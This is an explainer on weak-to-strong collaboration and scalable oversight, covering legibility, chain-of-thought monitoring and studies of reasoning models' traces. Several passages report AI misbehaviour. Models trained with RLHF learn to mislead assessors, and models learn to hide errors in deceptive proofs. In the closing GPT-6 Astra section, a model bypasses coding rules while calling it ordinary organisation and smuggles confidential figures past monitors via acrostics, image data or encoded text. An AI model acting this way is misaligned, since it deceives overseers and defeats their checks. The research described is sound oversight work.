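# Working with a stronger AI: what a weaker human or model partner must be able to follow

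## What is weak-to-strong collaboration?

Weak-to-strong collaboration is joint work on a single task by a stronger AI system and a weaker partner, which can be a person or a less capable model. The weaker partner does some of the work itself instead of only assigning or grading it. This matters because AI systems increasingly produce programs, proofs and analyses that the people working with them could not have produced, and those people still have to use the results, answer for them and sometimes take over partway through. Much of the research grew out of the related problem of how to train such a system when its teachers cannot tell good work from bad.

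### How feedback trains a model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy. In reinforcement learning, each rollout receives a numerical *reward*, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded rollouts more likely.

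In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. This reward model then scores far more rollouts than people could read. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check. For example, in one problem from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, Julie spends 8 dollars on green lettuce and 6 dollars on red, at 2 dollars a pound, and the model has to work out how many pounds she bought. A rollout that ends in 7 gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0.

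Many current models write intermediate text, known as a *chain of thought* or reasoning trace, before they answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) shapes this text only by rewarding correct answers, so a trace in plain sentences earns the same reward as one in private shorthand if both reach the same answer. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, describe such traces as optimised largely for a correct final answer.

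Human ratings have a different weakness. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, observe that RLHF is very effective as long as raters can tell whether a model has behaved well. It would stop working, they suggest, if a model wrote a million lines of extremely complicated code, for example, because nobody could reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted or was safe to run.

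People can struggle to assess a model's work well before the model is superhuman. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to assess outputs from before and after training. The assessors had 3 minutes for a question and 10 for a program. Training raised the share of outputs they approved by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The assessors' error rate on programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. They were short of time, and training had made the wrong answers more convincing.

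### Scalable oversight

*Scalable oversight* is the usual name for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not evaluate unaided. The phrase originally had a narrower meaning, covering work that people could evaluate but did not have time to check in every case. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. Its trainers want to maximise how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Since the user can't do this for every training example, the trainers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and the robot can pass these by hiding the mess under the rug.

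By 2022 the shortage was in supervisors' ability. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) wrote of supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". Testing a method for supervising such systems still requires someone who knows the right answers. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) had proposed keeping such a person available by having researchers "sandwich" the model between people who know less than it does and people who know more. Her leading example was health advice. Non-clinicians try to get good medical advice out of a model without help from doctors, who only grade the result at the end.

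Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified trial in which people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering specialist exam questions, or questions about a story they had no time to read. The assisted people beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. With only four people per task and 100 questions each, the results are better evidence that such experiments are feasible than of how large the benefit is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using these methods in production, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unclear whether they work on research tasks that are hard to supervise.

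### Four roles for the weaker party

Depending on the proposal, the weaker party may supply labels, judge finished work, watch work in progress, or do part of the work.

A *labeller* marks many examples as good or bad, and developers train the strong model on these labels. Burns and colleagues argue that the strong model may already have learned to tell good examples from bad in its earlier training, so the labels need only draw out that ability. This is how a model can outperform the supervisor whose labels it learned from, an effect they named weak-to-strong generalization. Any individual label can be wrong, but the labeller must be right often enough, and its mistakes must not form a pattern that the strong model learns instead.

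A *judge* rules on one particular piece of work and must get that ruling right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, set two conditions for this. Completeness means that a helpful system produces correct solutions and the judge accepts them. Soundness means that the judge rejects every incorrect solution, including those that a system of the same kind has written to fool it. Neither condition requires the judge to be able to write a solution. Some proposals help the judge, as in debate, where two AI systems argue for opposing answers.

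A *watcher* reads the chain of thought, or follows the system's actions, and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The watcher has to predict from the text what the system will do, which can be much easier than knowing whether its work is correct. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways this can fail: the text may leave out the information that matters, it may contain that information in a form the watcher cannot easily understand, or the watcher may read a clear text and still predict wrongly.

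A *partner* does part of the work, and only this role counts as collaboration here. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) calls the stronger member of the pair the senior and the weaker one the junior. It defines the senior's partial solution as intelligible to the junior if the junior could continue it for at least a few steps without making it fail. Tandem training rewards the senior for solutions that the two write by taking turns. A partner must therefore produce a sound next step, which a labeller, judge or watcher doesn't have to do. It need not be able to assess the earlier steps, and a junior can faithfully carry a senior's mistake forward.

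### One theorem, two proofs

An example from West and colleagues illustrates the differences. Someone asks a model to prove that the first *n* natural numbers sum to n(n+1)/2. The model might start a proof by induction by noting that the formula gives 1 for n = 1. The remaining step is to show that if the formula holds for some n, it also holds for n+1. Adding the next number gives n(n+1)/2 + (n+1), which equals (n+1)(n+2)/2, the same formula with n+1 in place of n.

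A strong model might instead open by defining a generating function, an infinite series that stores a sequence in its coefficients:

A(x) = x + 2x² + 3x³ + … = x/(1−x)²

Multiplying a series by 1/(1−x) replaces each coefficient with the sum of all the coefficients up to and including it. So the coefficient of xⁿ in x/(1−x)³ is 1 + 2 + … + n, and the binomial series gives the same coefficient as n(n+1)/2. This proof is just as correct as the one by induction, and the technique solves many problems that are hard to solve by induction. But suppose the weaker party knows induction and has never seen a power series.

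| Role | Given the induction | Given the generating function |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller | Marks the proof valid, with good reason | Guesses |
| Judge | Checks both steps | Tries the formula on small numbers, which leaves the argument unchecked |
| Watcher | Notices a wrong step as it appears | Notices trouble that the trace states in plain words, but misses a wrong coefficient |
| Partner | Writes the second step | Drops the senior's line and starts again |

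A labeller who guesses by habitually rejecting unfamiliar proofs will push the senior towards induction, and one who habitually approves them will push it towards algebra that looks impressive. The judge can add up the first ten numbers, get 55, and see that the formula also gives 55. This supports the theorem but not the proof, because the question gave the formula and a faulty argument would end with it too. An RLVR check that compared final answers would be useless here for the same reason. A watcher may be better placed than the judge if the trace contains a remark that the next step has no justification but will probably pass, since the watcher can understand that remark without knowing power series.

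If the junior abandons the senior's generating function and writes out an induction, the pair succeeds even though the senior's opening contributed nothing. The pair's success is therefore weaker evidence of understanding on tasks the junior could have done alone. The induction is also not the better opening for every partner, since someone trained in combinatorics could continue from either. West and colleagues similarly decline to define intelligibility in advance, because it may differ between settings and users. They test for it by checking whether the work still succeeds after it is handed over.

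### Weak models as stand-ins for people

In West and colleagues' experiments, the juniors were fairly weak language models, and the seniors were mostly somewhat better but still far from superhuman. The idea was to lower both levels of ability while keeping the gap between them. Burns and colleagues also used a weak model in place of the weak human, as do many studies of judges.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used models instead of people as judges to save money and work faster. Their study took about 5 million model generations. Using models also let Kirchner and colleagues set the gap in ability between the two parties by choosing how much computation went into training each, which nobody can do with people. They also thought that work a weaker model can check might be somewhat easier for people to check.

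Their own results on that last point were encouraging. They trained a model to write solutions to school arithmetic problems that a smaller model could verify. As training went on, people working under time limits became more accurate at assessing the model's honest solutions but less accurate on solutions written to deceive, which were also harder for the smaller model to catch. This agreement between people and the smaller model surprised the researchers, and it comes from one narrow kind of problem.

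A newer comparison found the opposite. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people and weaker models judge AI debates on little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised the people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the models, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Those two models had less room to improve than the people did, which makes the results harder to compare. But when the researchers gave models mistaken beliefs to start from, they still found no gain like the human one in most settings. A method that does little for a weak model may therefore help a person more.

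Among other things, the substitution leaves out that people tire, hurry and take shortcuts, whereas a model applies the same procedure to its thousandth case as to its first. For example, the programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. Formal analyses of oversight also tend to leave out these lapses, by treating human judgements as the definition of what is correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes them, with separate figures for how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly.

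People also know things that models do not. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the trial by Bowman and colleagues and found that, on the exam questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Answering when they knew and otherwise deferring to the assistant would explain part of the participants' original success. People's own knowledge adds less as models learn more.

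Persuasion affects both kinds of judge, though different arguments may persuade each. In one experiment, Recchia and colleagues found that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Burns and colleagues list a limitation of their set-up, which is that weak models may make different errors from the ones people will make. People also differ from one another. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in tests of AI shopping assistants. Success rates shifted by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer, and the simulations matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English worst.

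A reader replying to Cotra compared the non-expert to a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows roughly what they want but cannot tell whether the contract provides it, and the lawyer, who knows the law, does not know what the owner wants. An experiment that puts a weak model in the owner's place reproduces the owner's lack of legal knowledge, but it has no owner whose wishes the contract could fail to meet.

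## What does it mean to follow a stronger system?

A business owner can understand every sentence of a contract and still not know whether a court would enforce it. People can follow an AI system's work in one sense and be lost in another in much the same way. At least six different abilities go by the name of following:

- *Reading the steps.* Work is readable if the weaker party can understand its words and steps as written. The owner knows what each clause says.
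- *Predicting the next step.* Work is predictable if the weaker party can anticipate what comes next with some accuracy. An owner who has signed many leases expects a clause on repairs soon after the one on rent.
- *Checking the result.* Work is checkable if the weaker party accepts it when it is correct and nobody can make that party accept an incorrect version. The owner might hire a second lawyer for this.
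- *Continuing the work.* Work is continuable if the weaker party can take over partway through and still succeed. A trainee finishes the draft when the lawyer falls ill.
- *Knowing the aim.* The weaker party can tell what the system is trying to bring about. The owner knows whether the lawyer is after the best terms or a quick signature.
- *Foreseeing the effects.* The weaker party can work out what an action will cause. The owner sees who will bear the loss under this contract if a supplier goes bankrupt.

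Researchers use "legibility" for several of these, so training can make a model more legible in one sense and less legible in another. Kirchner and colleagues use it to mean how easily a model's output can be checked, and they point out that roboticists use it to mean how clearly a robot shows its intent.

### Reading the steps

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model score each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on both legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the user who set the task could read and follow the text without help. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that user would have needed to reach the same answer. To test the scoring, they damaged good chains of thought. Rewriting one in an invented language lowered its legibility score. Deleting an important step lowered the coverage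 score, though the remaining text was often just as readable.

Neither score measures correctness. A confused trace that explores several wrong paths can earn full marks for legibility if a person can follow it. The scores also leave out *faithfulness*, which is whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. Emmons and colleagues did not measure it because nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to assess faithfulness directly.

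Both scores depend on the reader. The generating-function proof contains every step that someone trained in combinatorics needs, but it has large gaps for someone who knows only induction.

### Predicting the next step

A junior model's ability to predict a senior's text is easier to measure, because the junior assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures. S(v) is the probability that the senior gives to token v at some point in the text, and J(v) is the probability that the junior gives it at the same point.

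The junior's *cross-entropy* on the senior's text is its average surprise at the tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_T that the senior actually wrote:

cross-entropy = −(1/T) Σₜ ln J(yₜ)

The unit is the nat. A junior that was certain of every token would score 0.

The *overlap* of the two distributions is the probability that both models place on the same tokens, which Jiao and colleagues then average over all positions:

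overlap = Σᵥ min(S(v), J(v))

It runs from 0, when the models have no possible next token in common, to 1, when they agree exactly.

Suppose a senior is solving 3x + 6 = 18 and has written "To solve this, we first". Only three tokens can come next:

| Next token | Senior | Junior | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtract | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| divide | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| factor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

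The last column adds up to an overlap of 0.8. If the senior writes "subtract", the junior's surprise is −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats. It is 0.92 nats for "divide" and 2.30 nats for "factor". Weighting these by how often the senior would write each word gives 0.7 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 2.30, an expected cross-entropy of about 0.90 nats.

The two measures can rank junior-senior pairs differently. If an exact copy of the senior replaces the junior, the overlap rises to 1, but the cross-entropy falls only to 0.80, because the senior's choice is uncertain and even an exact copy cannot guess it every time. If the original junior is instead paired with a senior that always writes "subtract", the cross-entropy is lower, at 0.69, although the overlap is only 0.5. A senior can therefore look more predictable just by becoming more certain of its choices. Jiao and colleagues controlled for this by subtracting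 each text's cross-entropy under the senior that wrote it.

On competition mathematics, the junior's average cross-entropy was 0.129 nats on text from an ordinarily trained senior and 0.118 on text from a senior trained alongside the junior. The junior therefore gave the senior's next token a geometric mean probability of about 88% in the first case and 89% in the second. The overlaps were 95.7% and 97.2%. These probabilities and overlaps are high partly because the junior was a copy of the senior from before the senior's reinforcement learning.

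Averages like these can hide the one step that matters. In a passage of 100 tokens, the junior might give 99 of them a probability of 99% and the remaining one a probability of 0.1%. The average cross-entropy would be 0.08 nats, lower than either of the figures above. But if the unlikely token is the one that introduces a generating function, the junior would almost never have thought of the proof. Jiao and colleagues cite evidence that part of what models gain from RLVR comes from the places where they differ most from the versions that existed before that training.

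Predicting the senior's text is also different from being able to continue it. To test continuation, Jiao and colleagues let the junior write some of the steps and measure handoff robustness, the share of the senior's solo performance that the pair retains. They caution that even a successful handoff doesn't show that the junior understood the senior's work, since it may have corrected the senior's errors or worked out part of the problem independently.

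### Knowing the aim

Roboticists had to separate predicting an action from knowing its purpose well before language models wrote chains of thought. For example, a robot arm might face two objects on a table, a green one slightly to the right and a red one slightly to the left. An onlooker who knows the robot is reaching for the green object expects its hand to go straight there. But the start of that movement tells little to someone who doesn't know the target, because the hand is heading almost equally towards both objects. If the hand first swings out to the right, its path is longer and odder, but the onlooker can soon tell which object is the target.

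Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call the straight path predictable and the curved one legible. Predictable motion is what an onlooker who knows the goal would expect, and legible motion lets an onlooker infer the goal. They argued that the two often conflict, and their experiments supported this. People had often treated legible motion as a by-product of predictable motion.

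Their model of the onlooker assumes that robots prefer cheap paths. For each possible goal g, the onlooker compares the path so far with the cheapest route:

P(path so far | g) ∝ exp(−[cost so far + cheapest remaining cost to g − cheapest cost of the whole trip to g])

The quantity in square brackets is the detour the robot would have made if g were its goal. A larger detour makes g less likely to be the goal.

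Suppose the cost function is the distance the hand travels, and the objects are 8 units ahead of the hand, with green one unit to the right of center and red one unit to the left. When the hand has moved 2 units forward on the straight path to green, it has made no detour if green is the goal and a detour of only 0.08 units if red is. An onlooker who first thought the two goals equally likely now gives green a probability of 52%. If the hand has instead swung 2 units to the right by that point, the detours are 0.85 units for green and 1.47 for red, and the probability of green is 65%. The swing makes the robot's whole trip about a tenth longer.

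Exaggerating a robot's movement helps only up to a point. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found that people read the robot's intent better when there was a limit on how far the movement could stray from what they expected. Movement beyond that limit confused them and made them less confident that they knew what the robot was doing. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) found that predictable and legible motion could both improve people's performance and trust in a physical task with a robot. It also extended the method to deception, in which the robot works out which path would suggest a goal other than its real one.

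Later research extended the distinction from movements to plans. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) treats predictability as the ability to guess how a partly observed behaviour will continue, which is close to what cross-entropy measures for text. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) also accounts for the observer's prior beliefs, so a plan may be clear to one observer but not to another.

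Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, tested whether showing intent helps a team. In one of their simulations, two agents had to meet at each food item to collect it, and only the leader knew the order. The leader chose either the most efficient moves or moves that revealed its next target, for example by keeping clear of other food. Teams generally finished at least as quickly with the revealing moves. The follower was a program that inferred goals by Bayes' rule, and a person might have missed the hints.

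In all these methods, the observer chooses from a list of possible goals. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges that the real goal may be missing from that list. This problem is minor when the choice is between two objects on a table, but more serious when a system has aims its partner has never thought of.

### Where the abilities come apart

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every inference. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in their paper *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had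 compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

None of this required anyone to understand the argument, but someone had to understand the theorem's statement, because a correct proof of a wrongly stated hypothesis would have passed all the other checks. Experts had vetted Mathlib's version of the statement for this reason.

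Mathematicians can already rely on the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in their own work, but taking over the argument that proves it will be much harder. No explanatory paper came with the proof. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked it the least "digested" of three new AI-assisted results. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, has posted a 265-page draft guide that reduces the problem to thirteen assumptions but proves none of them outright.

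Another claimed proof of the same hypothesis was readable but flawed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted the 940-page draft on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician had already spent months on it. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had told Vakil of problems in the argument.

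An error can go unnoticed in a proof much shorter than 940 pages. Let a = b. Then a² = ab, and subtracting b² from both sides gives (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Dividing both sides by a − b leaves a + b = b, so 2 = 1. Anyone who knows school algebra can read these steps, guess the next one and carry on from any of them. But the division is invalid because a − b is zero. Readers can tell that something is wrong here because the conclusion is absurd, but they wouldn't have that clue if it were plausible.

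Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to deceive, and it became better at hiding its errors. As training went on, GPT-4 rated more of the individual steps in the model's wrong solutions as correct. A reader who found most of the steps sound therefore learned little about whether the answer was right.

Behaviour can be easy to predict and still reveal little about its purpose. An AI agent might copy a company's files to a second server at two o'clock every morning. After a week, any employee could predict what it will do tonight, but not whether it is making backups or collecting the files for someone outside the company, since both purposes would produce the same routine. Chakraborti and colleagues note that an observer can predict a plan correctly and be wrong about the goal, if the agent does what the observer expects while pursuing a different goal.

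The difference would show when circumstances changed, for instance if the company told the agent to stop. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent in a new environment from its past behaviour alone, assuming an internal model of the world guides the agent's behaviour. A longer record of the same nightly routine would do little to reveal this agent's goal.

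The effects of an action can be hard to foresee even when the action and its purpose are clear. An engineer might read a one-line change that makes every server retry a failed request sooner, know that it is meant to reduce delays, and confirm in a test that it works. But the engineer would need to know how the whole system behaves to foresee that thousands of servers will now retry at once and overwhelm a struggling database. Sometimes the outcome is easier to foresee than the actions that lead to it. A club player facing a strong chess engine can be sure of losing without being able to predict the engine's moves.

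### Explaining and verifying

Kirchner and colleagues draw a related contrast between explaining how a model reasoned and letting others verify its answer. An explanation describes the model's reasoning, whether or not that reasoning was right, and can be arbitrarily complicated. Verification establishes whether the answer is right, regardless of how the model arrived at it. They compare checkable outputs to a court's written opinions, which let an appeal judge decide whether a ruling follows from the law and the facts without knowing what the first judge was thinking.

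Explanation and support can exist separately. An accurate account of a bad argument explains the answer without supporting it, and the Lean proof supports the Riemann hypothesis without explaining it. When an answer has both, they may not match. OpenAI presented its proof about the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow in both prose and Lean. In a paper Torres describes, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the two versions do not correspond, so the successful check of the Lean code does not show that the prose argument is correct.

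Kirchner and colleagues think that correctness matters more than understanding, especially when the stakes are high. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, take nearly the opposite view of mathematics and argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand. Much of this disagreement is about what the work is for. Checking a proof is enough for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but anyone who wants to use its ideas on another problem needs an explanation.

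An explanation also matters more when the worry is about the system itself. The employee watching the nightly copies could check that every file had arrived intact without learning why the agent copied them.

### What each role needs

The labeller, judge, watcher and partner each need a different mix of these six abilities.

| Role | Needs | Is helped by | Can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | Checking the result, with no pattern to its mistakes; foreseeing the effects when labelling actions | Reading the steps | Predicting the next step; continuing the work |
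| Judge | Checking the result in this particular case; foreseeing the effects when ruling on an action | Reading the steps, unless a machine can check them | Predicting the next step; continuing the work; knowing the aim, if the check withstands deception |
| Watcher | Reading the steps or observing the actions; predicting what the system will do; recognising a harmful aim or effect | Knowing the system's usual routine | Checking the result; continuing the work |
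| Partner | Continuing the work; foreseeing the effects of its own step | Reading the steps; predicting the next one; knowing the aim | Checking the earlier steps |

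## Do AI systems become harder to follow as they grow more capable?

RLVR rewards correct traces equally, however readable they are. A common form compares each attempt's reward with the average across several attempts at the same problem. Suppose three of four attempts at the lettuce problem reach the correct answer, 7. One is in plain English, one mixes English and Chinese, and one is a string of abbreviations. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.75, and all three correct attempts score 0.25 above it.

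A model's reasoning is readable at first because the model learned language from text that people wrote for one another. Reinforcement learning that checks only answers does nothing to preserve that style, which can then drift. If the developer also penalizes length to save computing costs, abbreviations score higher than plain English, and the reasoning drifts toward them.

An early sign of this came in January 2025 from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of good reasoning. Its answers improved greatly, but its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages. For its next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company started from readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. Emmons and colleagues found that R1 still occasionally switched to Chinese, whatever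 language the user had written in. A bilingual reader could follow such a trace, so their scoring can give a trace in the wrong language no marks for legibility but full marks for coverage.

### Handing over unfinished reasoning

Roytburg and colleagues tested whether weaker models could use stronger models' reasoning. They gave 12 openly available reasoning models 7,033 problems each: 5,000 from mathematics competitions (the MATH dataset), 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 1,585 logic puzzles from law school admission tests (LSAT). They cut the resulting 84,396 reasoning traces at regular intervals and gave each partial trace to two small models, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which had up to 1,024 tokens to finish the problem. They counted only problems that all 12 large models had solved, so every trace in the comparison had led the model that wrote it to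 a correct answer.

Their main measure, *first-order transfer utility*, is the junior's average accuracy over the course of the trace. If A(x) is the share of problems the junior gets right after seeing the first x% of the senior's steps, for x = 2, 4, …, 100, then:

first-order transfer utility = (1/50) Σₓ A(x)

A senior could score well on this by giving away the answer in its first sentence. *Second-order transfer utility* therefore measures how evenly the junior's progress is spread. If h(x) is the share of traces on which the junior first succeeds at x%, leaving out those on which it never does, then:

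second-order transfer utility = −[Σₓ h(x) ln h(x)] / ln 50

This measure is 0 if the junior always first succeeds at the same point, and 1 if its first successes are spread evenly across all points.

Suppose the researchers cut each trace only at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, and each senior has five traces. A senior that opens every trace with the answer scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. One that leaves the crucial step until the end of every trace scores 0.2 and 0. If the junior first succeeds at a different point in each of the five traces, and keeps succeeding after that, the senior scores 0.6 and 1. In the real data, the two measures were negatively correlated (−0.51). As a further check for giveaways, Roytburg and colleagues recalculated the first measure using only the text before the answer appeared, and the models' ranking changed little.

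| Model | Accuracy | First-order rank | Second-order rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 1 |
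| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 2 |

Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and first-order transfer utility, and conclude that the highest-performing models rank lowest for transfer. GPT-OSS-120B fits this pattern, ranking first in accuracy and 11th in transfer. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, ranked first and third in transfer. Across the 12 overall ranks in the table, the correlation is only about −0.17. Without the two GPT-OSS models, both from OpenAI, it is about +0.27, so the finding depends heavily on how one company's models write.

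Those two models write fairly briefly, and longer traces generally transferred better (a correlation of 0.68). Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens per trace and OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716. Length does not fully explain the pattern, because the negative correlation with accuracy barely changed when the researchers adjusted for length. Long traces are also harder for a person to read, which transfer utility does not measure.

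The same study tested whether traces a junior can continue are also easier for a weak judge to check. Small models read whole traces and judged whether each was correct. Some of the incorrect traces were genuine failures on problems that most of the large models got wrong. In the others, a larger model had inserted a wrong answer partway through and carried it to the conclusion with as few changes as possible.

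On competition mathematics, when Phi-3-Mini called a trace wrong, it was more often right if the trace came from a senior model with high transfer utility. The correlation was 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for genuine ones, although adjusting for length cut the second figure to 0.48. Phi-3-Mini's F1 score, which combines how often it is right when it calls a trace wrong with the share of wrong traces it catches, was 0.80 on Kimi-K2-Thinking's genuine errors and 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's.

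On the logic puzzles, when transfer utility was higher, the judge made fewer false accusations but caught no more of the inserted errors. On the science questions, no relationship remained after adjusting for length. A small model can redo a line of algebra from what is on the page, but it cannot confirm a chemistry fact it never learned. Being able to continue a trace therefore predicts being able to check it mainly when the trace contains all the information needed to check it.

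On 1,761 problems that all 12 models had solved, Roytburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between a trace's transfer utility and its scores from three reward models, including one that grades individual steps. Reward models may therefore not favour traces with high transfer utility, as some developers had hoped.

### Readable traces with missing steps

Emmons and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about models of the same generation. They scored five models on difficult questions, and average scores ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum for legibility and from 95.3% to 99.4% for coverage. No trace scored below half the maximum for legibility. The scorer deducted marks mostly for repetitive or convoluted reasoning.

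Both studies tested GPT-OSS-120B. It scored 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage, but ranked second to last when small models had to continue its work. These measures assume different readers. The coverage score assumes a reader as expert as the person who set the question, and some of the questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, which was written to be hard even for specialists. Such a reader can fill gaps in an explanation that would stop a model with a few billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strong model that did the scoring, may also have filled some gaps without detecting them.

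The high scores also cover only traces that led to correct answers. Emmons and colleagues excluded the rest because a difficult problem can leave a model confused, and they wanted to measure the clarity of its reasoning separately from its ability. This is sensible for comparing models, but a partner taking over a job that has gone wrong will be reading the kind of trace they excluded. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) used an AI judge to look for a more basic failure, text with no discernible meaning, and sometimes found it.

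### GPT-6 Astra

Newer models give more cause for concern. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how it played a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. In one version of the test, the model could carry information between turns only in notes it chose to keep, and it invented a notation for them. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to the game mechanisms in colours 8 and 10. Other notes recorded where the controls were and which way the player was facing.

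ARC Prize had seen other models do similar things, but Astra's notes were unusually precise and dense. They are close to meaningless without the game, though anyone who can see it can work out what they mean. Shorthand was clearly useful here because the notes were the model's only memory.

With these notes Astra scored at most 62.7%. In a second version, OpenAI's software preserved the model's reasoning between turns in a form that ARC Prize could not read, and the score rose to as much as 99.9%. The second version let the model keep more of its earlier work, so the comparison doesn't show that hidden reasoning is better reasoning. But a customer who wanted the best player would still choose the version with hidden reasoning.

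OpenAI can read Astra's full chain of thought, but its own tests are less reassuring about what a watcher would learn from it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model, the watcher, answers questions about what Astra did, such as whether a planted hint changed an answer, which steps Astra took to solve a problem, and whether it cheated on a coding task. The score multiplies the share of real cases the watcher catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A watcher that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

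Watchers that saw only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths. Watchers that also saw the actions generally did worse on Astra too. OpenAI traced most of the gap for the chain-of-thought-only watchers to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence they needed and was sometimes empty. Most of the difference disappeared when both models wrote longer reasoning of similar length.

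Some of Astra's reasoning was still misleading, even though a reader could understand every word. In one test, adding a patient's opinion to a health question shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning presented what looked like an independent argument. In another, which set impossible coding tasks, Astra got around the rules and described this as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more often admitted to bypassing a constraint.

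Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra was worse at hiding what it did. Both models had instructions to smuggle confidential figures out in a document. Sol hid them in acrostics and image data, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous blocks of encoded text.

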